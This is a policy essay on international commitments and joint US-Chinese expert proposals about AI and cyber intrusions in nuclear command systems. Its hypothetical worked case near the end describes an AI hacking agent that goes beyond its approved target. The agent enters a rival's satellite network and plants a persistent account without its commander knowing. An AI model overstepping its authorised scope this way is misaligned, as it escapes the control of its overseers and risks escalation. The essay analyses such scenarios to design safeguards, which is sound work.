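Britain and France made their clearest promise in a 2022 paper for the NPT review conference, in which they and the United States committed to maintaining human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In the same year, the British defence ministry said that it would keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. That wording allows AI in British nuclear command as long as politicians remain in charge.

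In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, called on China and Russia to match the three countries' promise. China partly did so at Lima. The United States and Russia have made no equivalent joint statement.

Russia argues that existing international law is enough to govern military AI, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It prefers to discuss the subject in an established group of experts on autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus. Under this approach, two governments could both claim human control even if one had an officer check every alert and the other only had an official who could switch the system off.

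Under India's 2003 nuclear doctrine, only civilian political leaders may authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. This rules out a launch decision by a machine, although the doctrine was not written with AI in mind. India has not endorsed the American declaration or the REAIM texts. In 2023 it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the resolution would duplicate the work of the existing expert group.

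Pakistan has long called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. He said that during the fighting with India that May, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. India and Pakistan have no publicly known agreement on AI.

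### Human control does not keep intruders out

The table compares the main texts with the two other interests that nuclear rivals share.

| Text | People decide on nuclear use | Stay out of others' nuclear command | Explainable or predictable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes, including actions that inform the decision | No | No duty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Dropped from the final version | No | Testing and auditing by each state |
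| Seoul summit, 2024 | Yes, including actions that inform the decision | No | Users should be able to explain outputs |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Yes, the decision itself | No | No duty |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | No | No specific duty |
| American and Chinese texts, September 2026 | Not mentioned | No | No duty |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 | Yes, if nuclear use counts as a major operation | No | No duty |

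A state could keep every promise in the second column and still break into its rival's warning system.

Nuclear powers have come closer to addressing cyberattacks on nuclear command in their threats than in their agreements. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to an attack on critical sites if disabling them would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Neither document limits these threats to physical attacks.

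Such threats may discourage a deliberate attack, but they do little to deter spying, which disables nothing. They also make it more dangerous to mistake spying for sabotage.

In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said they would strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The second statement commits each state to protect its own arsenal, possibly with better cyber defences, but not to stay out of the others' systems.

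The commitments on explainability are similarly incomplete. A user who can explain an alert is less likely to act on a false one, so everyone would be a little safer if states followed the Seoul text. But its signatories do not have to show anyone else how well their systems work. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be the first American-Chinese step in that direction, though neither side would be obliged to use the methods.

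### The reasons governments give

The Trump administration's main stated reason for going no further is that it wants to preserve American leadership. Trump said in September that this made him reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) describes him resisting curbs at the same summit where Xi urged safeguards. A year earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI.

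Bessent takes a similar view of cyber attacks. After Shenzhen, he said American laboratories' lead was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models attackers were using. A larger lead might help American companies repair flaws first, but it could also make Chinese commanders more suspicious of any American intruder they found.

China connects the subject to its other disputes with Washington. In Geneva, it raised American restrictions on its AI industry, and the dispute remained unresolved in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips three days before the presidents met. China also suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It argues that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first,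 and it wants other nuclear-armed states to adopt its no-first-use policy.

Some Chinese experts also object to the form cooperation might take. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. Her views are not official policy, though they fit Beijing's preference for rules made at the UN.

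In January 2024 Russia rejected an American proposal to resume arms control talks, citing Washington's support for Ukraine. Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient, which gives it little reason to accept new promises on AI. India's argument about duplication is more about where to negotiate than what to agree on, but the forum it prefers has worked for years without producing a treaty.

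In a 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States described human control over nuclear weapons as "long-standing policy", so their promise to maintain it required no change. Pakistan has called for binding limits on autonomous weapons, which suggests it would favour stricter rules, but its proposal does not cover intrusions into nuclear command.

Most of these reasons concern AI regulation, trade or the size of nuclear arsenals. None of the governments is publicly known to have explained why it will not promise to stay out of a rival's nuclear command systems. The American experts in Levite and colleagues' work gave reasons in private discussions, including wanting to keep a way of limiting missile attacks. A government that gave this reason officially would be admitting that it wanted to be able to break into those systems.

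## Joint expert proposals, measure by measure

American and Chinese experts have discussed intrusions into nuclear command much more openly than their governments have. Their nonbinding proposals show what informed people on each side would accept. Scholars give up little by endorsing a measure that might deprive a cyber command of a useful tool, so if even they reject it, their governments probably will too.

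### How the experts worked

Levite and colleagues' 2021 paper came from a project that the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began in 2017. The experts first checked that both governments would welcome the study, though neither promised to endorse it. They met six times in person and held more than ten online seminars, using only public information. The two teams then compared the English and Chinese texts word by word. The American team consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and the Chinese team consulted two researchers from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons.

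*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, ran for the US State Department. Players advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds they considered using AI to combine sensor data, then to support decisions and finally to choose targets, while adversaries developed their own AI and attacked the decision-support system. The players trusted advice from people more than from machines.

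That project produced 12 groups of confidence-building measures. It arranged the measures in each group by how much effort and international collaboration they would need, not by how well they would work. For crisis communication, they range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a hotline linking the American, Russian and Chinese presidents. The project drew on experts in Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area, so it is not evidence of what Beijing or Moscow would accept.

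Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the track-two dialogue that produced the parallel glossaries. It had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, supports the dialogue, and Forrest spoke at a Brookings event about it (Brookings, 2025). In an earlier set of essays from the dialogue, Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposed ways to decide which AI-related crises to address first, and other participants replied.

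In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two sets of proposals, one American and one Chinese, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed them by mid-September. Sisson and Jiang each gave their own view, so the proposals are evidence of agreement only where they overlap.

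### A pledge to stay out of core nuclear command

Levite and colleagues considered three versions of a pledge not to intrude into core NC3:

1. Both sides agree on a general description of the core, such as command posts, early-warning systems and the links between them, and stay out of whatever fits it.
2. Each side chooses systems to protect and gives the other a list.
3. Neither side says what its core includes. If one finds the other in a system it considers core, it says so, and the intruder leaves at once unless it can give a reassuring explanation.

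Under the third version, the defender does not have to list secret systems in advance, but by complaining it reveals that it has found the intruder and that the system matters. The rule also requires little of an intruder, which might leave anyway once found. Its main value is that both sides would expect a conversation. If the accused government was not responsible, it could help find out who was.

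Most Chinese participants welcomed the idea, partly because it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and to put its forces on higher alert. Most of the American experts feared that it would weaken deterrence. The American experts suggested instead that each government secretly study how its own operations against the other's nuclear command might go wrong, and rehearse the consequences in tabletop exercises.

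Levite and colleagues also considered limiting the pledge to peacetime. This would appear to preserve the wartime option the United States wants, but hackers often need months to get into a network, so a military that stayed out until war began might have no access when it wanted it. Both sides would also struggle to verify any version of the pledge, since a skilled intruder may go unnoticed.

Two more recent proposals are narrower. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Joe Biden, suggested in his reply to Sisson that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposed that they promise not to attack the AI systems inside NC3, including by corrupting their data. He also wanted the two sides to look for ways to avoid attacks on shared civilian and military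 systems that could cause misunderstandings.

Kahl's pledge restricts the use of AI, so human hackers could disable a command post without breaking it. Jiang's protects AI systems, so it would not cover an AI agent's attack on a radio link. Neither pledge clearly prohibits spying. To prove a breach of Kahl's pledge, the victim would also have to show that the intruder had used AI.

Kahl's support is still notable because most of the American experts had rejected a broader pledge five years earlier. But expert support may not be enough to change policy. Jiang observes that neither the United States nor China adopted the recommendations of the 2021 project.

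### Approval by leaders, or by any human

Leaders could keep the option of attacking nuclear command but promise to control its use. Levite and colleagues suggest declaring that in a conflict, only the authority that can order nuclear use may order an attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, whether by missile or cyber operation. Leaders have always reserved such decisions for themselves, but it is unclear whether this extends to cyber operations. A related proposal would hold leaders accountable for what their hackers do without permission.

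Levite and colleagues also want officials to review every cyber operation before it begins. Officials would consider whether the operation was legal, who was in command, what intelligence they might lose, what technical damage the operation might cause by accident and how other governments might react if they discovered it. Each government could do this alone and in secret. Levite and colleagues report no objection from either side, probably because these checks do not prohibit any operation.

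Sisson's September proposal would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. It protects more targets than the 2021 declaration but requires approval from someone less senior. A junior officer's approval would be enough unless the two governments also agreed on who could give the order.

Outsiders could rarely detect a breach of either rule, because an attack leaves much the same traces whoever approved it. But a government has its own reasons to comply, since an attack its leaders did not choose could bring unexpected retaliation.

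### Red lines for autonomous attacks

Jiang wants explicit red lines that prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

On nuclear command, Jiang and Sisson make almost the same proposal, that no attack should begin unless a person has decided on it. Their agreement is the clearest sign that experts on both sides could accept a common rule. It probably helps that the rule would still let a government order an attack, which avoids the main American objection to the 2021 pledge. But this also limits the rule's value, because it would not stop a deliberate intrusion.

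A red line against all AI in nuclear command has less support. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Tsinghua researcher Sun (2026) considers a complete ban unrealistic and thinks AI may bring benefits there too. Sun would divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into individual steps and look for the risks in each.

Breaches would be hard to detect because, as Kahl points out, an observer can rarely tell which military systems use AI. The victim of an intrusion might see that it moved at machine speed, but not whether a person had approved it.

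### Restraint toward strategic satellites

A promise not to attack early-warning and other strategic satellites would be narrower than a pledge covering all of NC3. Levite and colleagues thought the promise might be easier to agree on, because neither side would have to define its nuclear command or explain what each satellite was for.

The promise could cover only cyber operations or every form of attack. It could also ban spoofing, which sends false signals, while allowing jamming, which blocks real ones. Spoofing a warning satellite might make officers see missiles that do not exist, whereas if it is jammed, they lose its data and know that they have lost it.

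Many of these satellites are also useful in conventional war, which makes commanders reluctant to spare them. The United States openly seeks superiority in space. Jiang reports Chinese concern that commercial networks such as Starlink could quickly take on military roles in a crisis. A promise that protected every satellite carrying some nuclear traffic might also protect satellites guiding conventional attacks.

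In his reply to Sisson, Sun doubts that separating nuclear from conventional systems is practical, citing shared satellite communications. He would put more effort into judging the other side's intentions. Spying would be harder to detect than disruption, as with the 1972 promise about verification satellites.

### Responsibility for third parties

The Carnegie and Shanghai experts agreed that third parties made cyber intrusions into nuclear command much more dangerous. They considered a commitment by each government to control groups that:

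- act under its direction
- operate from its territory
- use capabilities it developed
- belong to allies over which it has considerable influence.

The two sides swapped positions on this measure. American experts favoured it and said they would see Chinese action as a meaningful gesture, while Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible in the political climate of the time. On both this measure and the pledge to stay out of nuclear command, the more enthusiastic side expected the other to change its behaviour more than it would change its own. A package of both might be easier to negotiate than either alone, though the project did not propose one.

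The usual problems of attribution would make a breach hard to prove, and AI also makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a capability. If the commitment covered models made by private companies, China might have to answer for anyone who downloaded a Chinese model, and the United States for the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic says used Claude.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn against using talks on AI risk to make China restrict its downloadable models. They expect Beijing to see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Joint research on making such models safer would be less contentious.

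### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline that a government could use to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Levite and colleagues had suggested using the existing defence hotline and expanding contacts between the two countries' computer emergency teams. The two presidents have since announced a channel for AI incidents.

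Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, gives the most practical account of what such a channel should carry. He wants it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and to leave arguments about blame until later. A short standard message would include:

- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender was about who caused it
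- any signs that someone had forged the evidence
- what the sender had done to contain it.

A standard form might reduce the delays that make Carla Freeman doubt the value of hotlines. Junior officials could fill in the technical facts before their leaders chose a political response, though they would still need permission to send it.

AI also creates a new problem for hotlines because it can imitate voices. Kahl suggests that both governments promise not to fake each other's official communications and agree on ways to check that a call or text is genuine. Jiang wants backup links, such as the proposed CATALINK system, for emergencies when ordinary communications have failed.

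A caller knows at once if a government does not answer, but may not find out until the crisis is over that an answer was a lie.

### Definitions and glossaries

Jiang wants China and the United States to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase for very different amounts of automation. Specialists usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval before acting. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless someone stops it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without supervision.

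These labels do not show how much thought a person gives to each decision. An officer who approves 200 recommendations in an hour is in the loop but has 18 seconds for each. Sun tells Sisson that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight. Three weeks after the Lima statement, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, widened the discussion from this phrase to the overall management of AI risks in nuclear command.

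A more useful definition might specify which decisions need a person, how long that person has to decide and what other information they can see. It would be harder to negotiate, because it would rule out some systems that either military might want. A government could check its own compliance, but a rival would have to inspect the government's command centre to check it.

The parallel glossaries are a less demanding approach. The American team wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and Tsinghua counts three reports on terminology from the dialogue so far. Separate glossaries let the teams record a disagreement without resolving it. They commit neither side to anything, but they could stop negotiators from signing a text that the two sides understand differently.

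Even people from the same country can use a term differently. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, AI researchers used "explainability" for technical methods that make a model's output easier to understand, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. Both groups could therefore accept an agreement to use "explainable" AI that gives neither what it expected.

### A worked case: an AI agent enters a satellite network

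Suppose a military hacking unit orders an AI agent to copy documents from a company that builds satellites for a rival. The agent finds a technician's password and uses it to enter the network that controls the rival's communications satellites, which carry both conventional and nuclear orders. It then creates an account there to keep its access. A commander approved the operation against the company but does not know about the second intrusion. The rival discovers it four hours later, in the middle of a dispute over an island.

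| Measure | Could it have kept the agent out? | Could it help afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge based on a description or list | Only if it covered these satellites and the unit restricted the agent accordingly | It would make clear that the intrusion broke a promise |
| Pledge based on notification | No | Yes, by alerting the agent's owner |
| Approval by leaders or another human | Only if they had asked where else the agent might go | Leaders could say more confidently what they had approved |
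| Red line against autonomous attack | Only if it covered this intrusion and the unit enforced it | It might make an honest explanation harder |
| Restraint toward satellites | Only if it covered spying and the unit enforced it | It would give the rival grounds to demand withdrawal |
| Control of third parties | No, the agent belonged to the military | Little |
| AI incident hotline | No | Yes, if both sides used it promptly |
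| Shared definition of human control | Only if it required approval for each new network | It could settle whether the original approval was enough |
| Parallel glossaries | No | They could prevent confusion over words such as "unauthorised" |

These promises could have stopped the agent only if the unit had turned them into technical limits. An instruction to avoid nuclear systems might not be enough, since the agent may not recognise one. Software that let the agent connect only to the company's network would be safer, and would not require a list of the rival's secret systems. But it would make the agent less useful, because hackers often have to pass through networks they did not know about in advance.

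Notification and the hotline would work best together after the discovery. The rival could report when and where it found the intrusion. The other government could then shut down the agent, say that it was investigating and send what it knew in Qi's format. The rival would see the activity stop, which would be better evidence than a denial.

In the earlier crisis example, a credible explanation persuaded the defender to wait. A prompt withdrawal might still be weaker evidence than that explanation, because an attacker with a second hidden way in could also appear to leave. If a spy were only one and a half times as likely as an attacker to withdraw, the estimated chance of an attack would fall from 20% to about 14%. That is above the 9% threshold, so the defender would still react.

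The red line could make it harder for the government to tell the truth about an intrusion. Admitting that the agent had acted on its own might be admitting to a violation, but claiming that a person had approved the intrusion would be confessing to a hostile act. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to treat a promptly reported accident differently from a deliberate attack. Kahl's proposal to define accidental, unauthorised and intentional disruption would be a useful start, though a government could still disguise a deliberate operation as an accident.

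### How much to ask for

Experts also disagree about whether official talks should cover military commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings at which government specialists exchange methods for testing AI models and reducing their risks. The meetings would start with models that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and with failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on concessions from the other. Red lines might come later, once the talks had built some trust.

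MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They think two other analysts expect too much. Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain AI development, and Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines.

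CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, calls military AI the most tractable topic because the United States and China both want to avoid unintended escalation. It recommends working-level talks on how human control of nuclear weapons would operate in practice, and extending the discussion to conventional weapons. It also asks what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

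Some critics fear that such talks would encourage concessions to Beijing or constrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomats can use talks to deliver firm warnings, and that Washington already has a policy on military AI to work from. They acknowledge that China's record on the 2015 cyber agreement warrants caution.

Experts from the same country disagree, as Sun and Jiang do. Sun would build on the existing consensus about nuclear weapons and advises against rushing into substantive military talks, while Jiang wants red lines and a military hotline.

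A technical exchange could have made the satellite incident less likely if it had taught the hacking unit better ways to contain an agent. But MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda focuses on the risks of AI models in general, and might never reach a secret military unit. Stokes and Remler's agenda would deal with such an incident directly. It too would start with an exchange of views and move towards norms and standards only over time. At first, the main practical difference between the two would be whether military officers took part.
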